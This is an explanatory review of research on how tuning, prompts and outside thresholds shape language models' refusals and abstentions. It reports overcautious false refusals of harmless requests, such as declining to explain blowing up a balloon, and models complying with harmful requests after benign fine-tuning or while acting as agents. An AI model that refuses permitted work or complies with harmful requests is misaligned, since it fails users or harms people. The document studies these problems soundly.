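A model can learn to decline only when instructed to. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt of any application that relies on such refusals.

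This result is surprising, because half the training prompts had no instruction either. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses a model produces during training. If the model almost never declines without being asked, it is rarely rewarded for declining and so doesn't learn to do it on those prompts.

Supervised tuning doesn't have this limitation, because the refusals are already in the data. The models tuned by Gekhman and colleagues declined over 40% of the test questions after learning from examples with "I don't know" as the response. Wang and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show that all trained refusals need an instruction. But the experiment fits Moon's finding that naming a way to decline changed refusal rates far more than the stated threshold did, and it's a good reason to test a model with the exact prompt it will be used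 with.

### The order of knowledge and safety tuning

Many developers want a model to decline both harmful requests and questions it can't answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which of these to train first. They used CRaFT, an existing method, for knowledge refusals, and FalseReject, which aims to reduce refusals of harmless requests while keeping refusals of harmful ones, for safety. The table shows results on TriviaQA.

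| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, knowledge then safety | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, safety then knowledge | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge then safety | 44.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety then knowledge | 41.1% | 15.3% | 43.6% |
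| Gemma 2 9B, as released | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, knowledge then safety | 67.5% | 8.8% | 23.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, safety then knowledge | 43.6% | 11.5% | 44.9% |

All three models lost more correct answers when safety tuning came before knowledge tuning than when it came after. The difference between the two orders was 24 points for Gemma and 15 for Llama, but under 4 for Qwen. With knowledge tuning first, Gemma's wrong answers fell by more than half and its correct answers fell by less than one point, a far better trade-off than in either Trust-Align model.

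Safety tuning first also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The model scored 65.5% as released, 66.6% with knowledge tuning first and 35.3% with safety tuning first. Son and colleagues suggest that safety tuning broadly suppresses answers, and that knowledge tuning afterwards can't restore them.

That explanation doesn't fit all the figures. Knowledge tuning alone lowered Gemma's correct answers on TriviaQA to 53.3%, and safety tuning alone lowered them to 45.5%, but safety tuning after knowledge tuning brought them back up to 67.5%. Perhaps FalseReject, which contains many harmless requests that the model should answer, undoes some of the needless refusals that knowledge tuning leaves behind. But then it is hard to see why FalseReject lowered correct answers so much when applied directly to the released model. Repeated runs with different random seeds would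 show how much of these differences is due to chance.

The experiment compares stages of refusal training on released models, which their developers had already put through safety training and preference optimisation. It therefore doesn't show which order of stages would work best when starting from a base model.

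## How does tuning change refusals of harmful and harmless requests?

Researchers measure safety refusals by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which should be high, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which should be low. The shares of correct, wrong and unanswered replies are of little use for this, because a safety refusal doesn't depend on whether the model knows the answer. Supervised tuning on a few hundred suitable examples can make a model refuse far more harmful requests, but it tends to increase refusals of harmless ones too. Further tuning on ordinary instructions can then make the model refuse fewer harmful requests again.

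A model's refusal rate on harmful requests or on harmless ones can mislead when reported alone. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. When harmful requests are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even if the model refuses few of the harmless requests. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It then refuses 95 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes.

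Most tests of false refusals use harmless requests that look harmful, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Models refuse these far more often than they refuse everyday requests. The resulting rates are useful for comparing models, but they overstate how often an ordinary user gets a false refusal.

### Refusals before any tuning

Base models already refuse many harmful requests. In 2024 tests, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Base and chat versions both refused only about 3% of harmless requests. Only replies that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" counted as refusals, so the true rates may be higher. The base models' other replies weren't necessarily harmful, since some only repeated the instruction.

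The base models had learned to refuse during pretraining. Each request appeared in a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and a refusal is a plausible next line for an assistant who has just received a harmful request. A small change to the dialogue can greatly change how often a model refuses. Pythia 12B, a base model pretrained on a public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format and all of them when the prompt first described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite.

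One suspected source of these refusals is chatbot text in the pretraining data. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people posted its replies across the web, and later pretraining runs probably included some of them. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT. Developers' choices may also have contributed. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5.

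Chatbot text in the pretraining data can't fully explain why base models refuse harmful requests, because LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of them. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some included statements that it didn't understand the request or wasn't able to help. Refusals from Vicuna, its chat version, contained long moral explanations instead. Chatbot text may therefore explain why newer base models sound so much like chat models when they refuse. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could account for some of its odd replies.

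The base and chat versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 have the same internal pattern when they refuse requests. Tuning seems to have strengthened a tendency that these base models already had, much as Hewitt and colleagues found for following instructions in general. The patterns matched less closely in LLaMA 1, where tuning may have changed more.

### A few hundred safety examples

Instruction tuning does not automatically make a model refuse more. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that several popular open models tuned only on general instructions sometimes answered requests for help with crimes. Models tuned on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, such as Vicuna, were an exception because they had learned to imitate some of ChatGPT's refusals, although nobody had chosen the data for safety.

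Bianchi and colleagues measured how much safety data a model needs. They tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a malicious instruction with a safe response written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and most of these responses were refusals. The tuned versions of each model differed only in the number of safety examples, so the comparison isolates their effect in supervised tuning.

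Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made harmful replies much less common and barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, the models also began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?", even though the largest safety set made up only about 9% of the training data.

The measurements were rough by current standards. Harm was measured mainly with a small language model, which often scored helpful answers as harmful. The test for false refusals had only 50 prompts, so each one moved the rate by two percentage points. The overall pattern has held up, and more recent studies have examined why models tuned to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones.

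### How the refusal begins

The form of the safety responses matters a good deal. *Refuse without Refusal* took safety examples from the dataset that Bianchi's team had built and divided each response into a refusal statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reason for refusing. It then rewrote the responses to keep only the statement, keep only the reason, or move the statement to the middle or end.

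They tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. They used only supervised tuning and varied only the form of the safety responses. A larger Llama model judged the replies and did not count partial refusals or overly cautious replies to harmless requests as help.

The table shows how often the tuned Llama and Mistral models complied with requests. The harmless requests all look harmful. The two figures for harmful requests come from separate test sets.

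| Safety responses in the training data | Llama, harmless | Llama, harmful | Mistral, harmless | Mistral, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 40% | 2%, 2% | 52% | 1%, 0% |
| Reason, then statement | 56% | 2%, 4% | 60% | 3%, 2% |
| Statement only | 46% | 3%, 2% | 55% | 5%, 1% |
| Reason only | 65% | 2%, 6% | 76% | 4%, 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 63% | 3%, 2% | 75% | 4%, 3% |
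| Reason only, naming the request | 75% | 4%, 5% | 84% | 6%, 8% |

The usual form, a statement followed by a reason, produced the most false refusals. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model tuned on that form responded with an apology, a refusal to help with anything that might cause damage, and advice to be careful when handling balloons. The model tuned on reasons alone gave instructions for blowing up the balloon.

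Reasons specific to the request worked best. An explanation that begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" connects the refusal to counterfeiting, whereas "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal" could follow any harmful request. With specific reasons, Llama helped with 75% of the harmless requests, nearly twice as many as with the usual form.

Removing the statement raised Mistral's compliance with harmful requests from 1% or less to between 4% and 6%, and to as much as 8% with reasons that named the request, although the paper describes the loss of safety as rare. Whether 24 to 32 more points of help with harmless requests justifies this increase depends on how dangerous the harmful requests are. On four other tests, which used adversarially worded requests, the models tuned on reasons alone did about as well as those tuned on the usual form. Average scores on six general tests differed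 by at most 1.5 points between the three main versions.

The false refusal rates are also higher than they would be in a typical release, because safety examples made up a fifth of the training data, more than twice the largest share that Bianchi and colleagues tried. The comparison between forms is more informative than the rates themselves.

A model tuned only on reasons for refusing may respond to a harmful request by explaining that the act is dangerous and illegal without writing "I can't", and phrase matching would count that response as compliance.

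#### Why a fixed opening causes false refusals

When hundreds of training responses open with nearly the same words, a model can reduce its loss by learning when to produce that opening, and words such as "kill" or "shoot" are an easy cue. Putting the refusal statement first also commits the model to refusing before it has written anything about the request, which may explain why moving the statement to the end helped.

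Several other tests in *Refuse without Refusal*, all on Llama, support this account. In one, the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every safety response that contained only a reason. Compliance with harmless requests fell from 65% to 45%, close to the 40% for the usual refusal statement, although the new opening has nothing to do with refusing. In another, they replaced the fixed refusal statement with 15 different wordings, and compliance rose from 40% to 55%. So repetition explains much of the problem, but varied refusal statements still did worse than having no refusal statement.

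Another test measured which words in a harmless request most affected the start of the model's reply. For the model tuned on the usual form, a risky-looking word mattered most in 48 of 79 requests, and words that conveyed the request's meaning mattered most in 7. For the model tuned on reasons alone, words that conveyed the request's meaning mattered most in 78 of the 79.

A test of individual keywords is less convincing than the paper suggests. The researchers added the refusal statement only to training examples that contained one chosen word, then tested the model on 50 harmless requests for each of five words. Compliance with "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was the chosen word, and hardly changed when another word was chosen. But compliance with "money" requests fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was chosen and to 42% when any other word was chosen, so most of the drop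 did not depend on the keyword. For "kill", the drop from 82% to 76% was a difference of three requests.

The form of the response also affected compliance without any tuning. The researchers gave the base models a prompt with five worked examples, two of them about safety. Llama complied with 83% of harmless requests when the safety examples gave only reasons and 59% when they used the usual form. For Mistral, the figures were 70% and 47%. Neither model complied with more than 6% of harmful requests in either case. This suggests that the effect comes from how a model generalises from examples, whether they are in its training data or its prompt.

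### Ordinary tuning after release

Companies often train a finished chat model further on their own data, which may contain nothing harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how this affects safety refusals. They applied supervised tuning to eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets and three random seeds. They produced 138 tuned versions, most with LoRA and the rest by fully fine-tuning two of the models on three of the datasets.

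Two model judges labelled each reply to 288 harmful requests as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. In 98.7% of the LoRA cases, they agreed on whether the reply complied. Because deflections have their own label, the compliance and refusal rates do not add up to 100%.

Tuning on the three datasets of general or coding instructions usually weakened refusals. Across the seven main models, the median rise in compliance with harmful requests was 22 percentage points for both general datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for the coding dataset, Code-Alpaca. As released, most of the models complied with under 4% of harmful requests, so a 22-point rise would bring them to roughly one in four.

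The other two datasets each covered a specific task, math word problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA. Tuning on them changed harmful compliance by only a few points, except that tuning OLMo 2 13B on GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points.

The table covers the 15 LoRA versions of each model. Cao and colleagues classed a version as weakened if its compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points.

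| Chat model | As released | Versions weakened | Compliance, weakened | Compliance, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% | 0–1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% | 1–4% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% | 2–15% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% | 0–8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% | 1–11% |
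| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% | 0–1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% | 0–3% |

A low rate of harmful compliance at release did not prevent a high rate after tuning. Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.7% and ended as high as 59%, while Gemma 3 12B started at 7.3% and never passed 24%. Full fine-tuning raised harmful compliance more than LoRA did, and the 18 fully tuned versions had rates between 41% and 84%.

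Results also varied with the random seed. Versions of the same model tuned on the same data with different seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by up to 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds weakened refusals and others did not. A safe result from one run doesn't guarantee a safe result from the next, so developers need to retest each version they intend to use.

#### Why the refusals weaken

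A model might refuse less often because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but acts on the difference less often. To separate these explanations, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of each released model and applied them unchanged to its tuned versions. Using internal states from the end of the request, the classifiers still distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 tuned versions, including the one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

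The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the reply, where the internal states for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. Versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between the two, compared with 87% for the others. Less separation remained in versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more.

This rules out the simplest kind of forgetting, though a classifier shows only what information is present, and the model may not use it. Laubrock's classifiers gave a similar result for true and false statements.

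It is less certain why general instructions do more damage than mathematics problems. Alpaca's requests are varied, and nearly all are followed directly by help. A model could infer from them that it should help with any request, which is much harder to infer from word problems. This explanation also fits the early models that Bianchi and colleagues tested, but it doesn't explain GSM8K's effect on OLMo 2.

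One remedy is to mix some safety examples into the new data. Evidence from Bianchi and colleagues suggests that a few hundred might be enough, but they tuned base models, and a finished chat model could respond differently. The examples could also bring back false refusals, especially if they all begin the same way.

### Open models in December 2026

Most current chat models refuse direct requests for help with something harmful. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from a Stanford University research group, lists results for 81 models on 400 such requests and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. The rates at release in the table above are consistent with this, except for Ministral's. Newer tests therefore use more difficult situations or also measure false refusals.

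Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December. The index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. The score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, with more weight on refusals.

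A combined score like this can hide large differences, so anyone choosing between models needs the separate rates. If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as helping with harmless ones, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and helped with 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, the same as a model that refused 90% and helped with 88%. The first would frustrate users by not helping with 30% of harmless requests, while the second would comply with ten times as many harmful ones.

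The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, in areas such as cyberattacks, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other subjects where people disagree about the right response. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles borderline requests, where false refusals may be more common.

Artificial Analysis runs open models on its own machines without a separate safety filter, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. It tests proprietary models through their developers' services, which may include filters. Both sets of scores reflect realistic use, but a gap between an open and a proprietary model may come from those filters rather than from training.

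#### When a model can act

Two days later, Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' blind votes, published a test of 15 open models working as agents, which can use tools. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model attempted every request five times in an isolated environment without internet access, and other models judged whether it had helped.

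The models complied with harmful requests in about 15% of runs on average. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. The models complied more often with requests involving fraud (18.9%) than cyberattacks (11.6%). The test included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure how often the models with the lowest rates would refuse those.

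Over five attempts at the same request, the average rose to 28.8%, and M3.1 Flash reached 68.3%. Five attempts give a model more chances to comply, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the models' defences loosen under repeated requests, as 凤凰网科技 describes it. If every request had the same 15% chance on each attempt, models would comply at least once with about 56% of them. The much lower actual figure means compliance was concentrated in certain requests, while models refused many others every time.

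A model's first action was closely related to whether it complied. Models complied in 26.9% of runs that began with tool use and 2.1% of runs that began with text. A model that is going to refuse will naturally begin with text, so this difference doesn't show that writing first makes a model safer. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking some action. A grader that read only the final message would record those cases as ordinary refusals.

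## Which version should be deployed, and how should the choice be tested?

The choice depends mainly on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an unanswered question. A tuned model is usually the only practical option for open conversation, but a base model can do better at supplying facts or completing text in a fixed format. The wording of the prompt, or a confidence threshold applied outside the model, can matter as much as the version.

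### The cost of each outcome

Let a wrong answer cost L, an unanswered question h and a correct answer nothing. The cost h might be the few minutes a person spends answering instead, and L the harm from acting on a false answer. In the invented example of 1,000 questions, where the base model got 350 wrong and left 250 unanswered and the tuned model got 500 wrong and left 50, the average costs per question are:

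base model: 0.35L + 0.25h

tuned model: 0.50L + 0.05h

Let L be the loss from a wrong answer and h the loss from an unanswered question. The tuned model adds 0.15L through more wrong answers and saves 0.20h through fewer unanswered questions, so its total loss is lower only while L is below 1.33h.

This is the same tie that the threshold score gave at t = 0.25. An answer with probability p of being right costs (1 − p)L on average, and declining costs h, so answering costs less when p is above 1 − h/L. That break-even probability is the threshold t, so L/h = 1/(1 − t), and L = 1.33h gives t = 0.25. The cost per question equals h × (1 − U), where U is the threshold score, so published scores convert directly into costs. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) mentions that evaluations use thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. These thresholds suit cases where a wrong answer costs 4 and 10 times as much as an unanswered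 question, respectively.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold t | Base model | Tuned model | No model, a person answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = h | 0 | 0.60h | 0.55h | h |
| L = 1.33h | 0.25 | 0.72h | 0.72h | h |
| L = 2h | 0.5 | 0.95h | 1.05h | h |
| L = 20h | 0.95 | 7.25h | 10.05h | h |

In a trivia helper, a wrong answer may be no worse than none, in which case L equals h and the tuned model has the lower total loss. In a clinical tool that looks up drug doses, a pharmacist could answer in a few minutes, and a wrong dose could easily be 20 times as bad as having to ask. The base model then has a lower total loss than the tuned one, but still seven times the loss of sending every question to the pharmacist. A comparison of two versions should therefore always include the option of using neither. With these counts, the base model is worth using only while L is below 2.14h, and the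 tuned model only while L is below 1.9h.

L should allow for the mistakes that users catch. If users notice 60% of wrong answers and then ask a person, at cost h, and each mistake they miss costs M, L is about 0.6h + 0.4M. Assuming a low catch rate is safer, because people often accept wrong outputs. h also varies. A clear refusal can go straight to a person, but someone may have to read a page of stray text before realising that it contains no answer.

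#### When some mistakes cost more than others

A single value of L is often too crude. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores each of 15,000 questions separately by how much harm a failure would do. Language models were given four questions at a time and picked those where failure would do the most and the least harm, and a statistical model turned these picks into a scale. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on the judgements of 25 people.

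In their scheme a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and a needless refusal loses C. A model should answer when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

This is the same break-even rule, with each loss measured relative to the value of a correct answer. If C is 2, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being correct is at least 50% for a question with L = 5, and at least 86% for one with L = 20.

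Which model scored best depended on how serious mistakes were. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 62% of the questions it should have declined. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 62% and 92%. Gemini scored higher overall, at 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better in subjects where mistakes mattered little. Half of the questions in this test call for a refusal, which favours cautious models. The ranking might reverse in an application with few such questions.

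### How many questions settle the choice

A test set is only a sample of the questions a model will receive, so the version with the lower average loss in the test may not have the lower loss in use. At L = 1.5h, the base model in the example has an average loss of 0.775h per question and the tuned model 0.80h. The order would reverse if 17 of the tuned model's 500 wrong answers had been right, or if the grader had misjudged 17 replies in one direction.

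The transition table shows how much the cost changed on each question, so it can be used to estimate the uncertainty in the difference. At L = 1.5h the difference is 0.025h, with a 95% interval from −0.012h to 0.062h. If the true rates matched the observed ones, about one in eleven repeat tests of this size would still favour the tuned model. With 100 questions and the same rates, about one in three would.

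The break-even point is uncertain too. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.15h to 1.6h with 1,000 questions, and from about 0.85h to 3.2h with 100. The trivia helper, at L = h, falls within only the 100-question interval. A team that knows only that L is between h and 2h should probably improve that estimate before collecting more questions.

### Telling the model to decline

An instruction in the system prompt is easy to try. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on three released models that take images as well as text. They gave each model 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image, because the question was vague, subjective, missing context or based on a false premise.

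One instruction told the model to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence. Another told it to refuse any request that "should not be answered", without giving a reason. These two raised refusals by 18.4 to 45.2 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests changed refusals by −2.3 to +13.2 points, so the larger increases came from what the instructions meant, not merely from the extra text in the prompt.

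Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it also changed refusals, lowering them by about 8 points in both InternVL3 models and raising them by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across all three instructions, moving the text changed whether a model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of the questions. A prompt that works well with one model therefore needs to be tested again with another.

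A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on these questions. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of refusal, using a prompt that encouraged it when evidence was insufficient.

| Model and test | Answerable, correct | With the instruction | Unanswerable, declined | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B, images | 37.5% | 6.1% | 33.2% | 93.8% |
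| Qwen3.5-2B, mathematics | 71.3% | 67.5% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, questions needing several facts | 48.3% | 36.0% | 83.3% | 90.9% |

On the image questions, the instruction made LLaVA nearly useless to anyone with an answerable question. On mathematics, Qwen3.5-2B's correct answers fell by less than 4 points and its correct refusals rose by 11 points, a change many users would accept.

A milder hint can also help. Lei and colleagues compared prompts on four models. Without a hint, the models answered more than 70% of the questions, though they should have refused half. A short hint that refusing was allowed raised their scores by 0.07 to 0.13. Asking the models to weigh the consequences of a mistake before answering helped less consistently, with gains ranging from almost nothing to 0.14.

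#### Instructions against further training

Suresh and colleagues also trained each model on 10,000 examples in four ways: supervised tuning and three forms of preference optimisation (DPO, ORPO and SimPO). ORPO combines supervised tuning and preference learning in one stage. The models were already finished releases, so the table shows the effect of adding training to what their developers had done. Each cell gives the refusal rate on the 900 questions, first without an instruction and then with the evidence instruction before the question.

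| Model | As released | Supervised | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9%, 40.9% | 87.7%, 99.7% | 40.4%, 75.1% | 83.9%, 99.1% | 20.0%, 48.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6%, 65.4% | 90.3%, 98.3% | 31.1%, 70.4% | 87.3%, 96.7% | 27.7%, 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7%, 65.0% | 94.9%, 99.9% | 88.7%, 92.8% | 94.2%, 99.6% | 38.9%, 69.8% |

Supervised tuning and ORPO raised refusals far more than an instruction did, while SimPO hardly changed them. DPO had a large effect on the Qwen model and a small one on InternVL3-8B, so the method alone doesn't predict the result.

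Many of the added refusals also included an attempt at an answer. These mixed replies made up as much as 31% of all replies after supervised tuning and 33% after ORPO. They are awkward in practice because a user may act on the answer while the software records a refusal. None of the trained models refused a plain request to describe an image, but that request is so easy that the result is weak evidence of how they would handle harder answerable questions.

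### A threshold outside the model

Software can also decide when to decline. The model always answers, a separate step estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the software withholds answers whose estimate falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of questions answered, which was not true of the thresholds that Moon stated in prompts.

Moon built such a system from P(True), a model's estimate of the probability that its earlier answer is correct. Raw P(True) is too high to use directly, and answering only when it reached 0.75 scored worse than declining every question. Moon therefore used answers already marked right or wrong to replace each P(True) value with the share of answers near that value that were right. The table compares the result with the prompt line that offers "I abstain", averaged over 12 checkpoints, with L set to match each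 threshold.

| Threshold | L | Answered, outside threshold | Answered, prompt line | Cost, outside threshold | Cost, prompt line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2h | 46% | 7% | 0.82h | 0.95h |
| 0.75 | 4h | 17% | 9% | 0.95h | 0.97h |
| 0.9 | 10h | 4% | 8% | 0.99h | 1.05h |

The advantage is clear only at 0.5, where the outside threshold did better in all 12 checkpoints. At the stricter thresholds, changing the grades of two or three replies per checkpoint would erase it. The models were small and the questions were hard, and at 0.75 and 0.9 neither method did much better than passing everything to a person.

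The conversion also has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and did worse than declining them all. It did about 0.28h worse per question than the prompt line. PopQA includes many obscure facts, so a high P(True) was probably a less reliable sign of a good answer there than on TriviaQA. When the conversion was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but still beat the prompt line at a threshold of 0.5. A team that fits a threshold on easy questions and then receives hard ones will let through too many wrong answers.

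Labelled answers take work to collect, but a few hundred may be enough. For the final Olmo 3 model at a threshold of 0.75, a conversion fitted on 100 labelled answers did worse than declining everything. A conversion fitted on 200 did slightly better than declining everything, and increasing the number to 2,540 improved the result little further.

#### Control without training the model to decline

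In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model to decline has any benefit that an outside threshold can't provide. They set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions, then compared the error rates among their answers.

At a fixed coverage c, the error rate can fall for only two reasons:

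error rate = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions, A is the net number of answers that training corrected divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of declined questions that the original model had got wrong. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong. The error rate on the remaining 700 answers is then 160/700, or 23%. If training also corrects 35 of those 160 errors, the rate falls to 18%, even though the model is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

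This is close to what happened with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. On average, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL models declined. A threshold based on repeated sampling, applied outside the model, reached 84.6% without any training. TruthRL still made fewer errors at the same coverage because training had also improved its answers.

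Their alternative, TAPS, trains the model only to answer correctly and leaves all refusals to the threshold. In training, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else loses 1. A small classifier then uses the model's internal state to estimate whether each answer is right. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TAPS's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and 8.1 below that of R-Tuning, the supervised method that teaches refusals from a model's own mistakes.

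TAPS's advantage over TruthRL came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAPS was on average 0.3 points worse. The stronger argument for TAPS is that an application's developers can move the threshold at any time, whereas three TruthRL models trained with different rewards for declining usually answered nearly the same share of questions. All three starting models were tuned releases, so the study doesn't show how the method would work on a base model. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so the classifier needs refitting after training. The classifier also learns from labelled answers, and Moon's transfer result is a reason to check it on every new kind of question.

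### Asking several times

Another signal is whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly. Khalil and Mourad's contest system, built on the base gemma-3-27b, kept only answers that recurred in a large enough share of samples, and the required share varied with the question. When asked for the city where a person died, the system answered only if at least 40% of 128 samples agreed. Over the whole contest, it returned an empty reply to 89% of the questions that had no answer, and 72% of its empty replies were right. A counting rule can therefore let a base model decline to answer even if it hasn't learned to refuse in words.

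Agreement between samples is weaker evidence of correctness in other settings. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples for each attempt at a question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. When the smaller gpt-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. A model that has learned a mistake will repeat it, so more samples can't reveal the error.

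Lei and colleagues found that agreement among five samples helped little in two small open models. Using it changed the models' scores by −1.5 to +0.2 points out of 100, while using the probabilities of the answer's own tokens added 1.1 to 6.8 points. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. If so, agreement should work better with base models. That would fit Khalil and Mourad's results, but neither study tested it directly. Sampling 64 answers also means generating 64 times as much text.

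### Passing questions to a person

A refusal is most useful when someone else answers the question. Gupta (2026) studied such a case in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, using 47,837 computer support requests that software could send to one of eight queues or pass to a person. The penalty was 0 for a correct queue, 1 for passing the request to a person and 5 for a wrong queue, so the two options broke even when the software's choice had a 0.80 probability of being correct.

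Gupta tried several thresholds on one set of tickets and tested the best one on another set. For a simple statistical classifier, the best threshold was 0.60, which lowered the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472 and wrong choices from 15.3% to 3.5%, with a person handling about 30% of the tickets. This threshold was below 0.80 because the classifier was underconfident. It was right on about 73% of tickets when its stated confidence was between 50% and 60%, and on about 85% when its stated confidence was between 60% and 70%, so its accuracy passed 80% at a stated confidence of roughly 60%.

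The language models had the opposite problem. When given worked examples, GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence for every ticket but was right on 46%. After Gupta corrected the confidence figures, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every ticket to a person at the 0.80 threshold. The eighth handled 19 of the 1,000 tickets, all correctly. The models saw only the queue names and a few examples, so a prompt with full definitions might have done better.

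Gupta repeated the analysis of the simple classifier for 16 combinations of costs. In 14 of them, the chosen policy beat both handling every ticket automatically and sending every ticket to a person. In one of the other two, because of sampling error, the threshold that looked best on the first set of tickets did 0.2% worse on the second set than no threshold.

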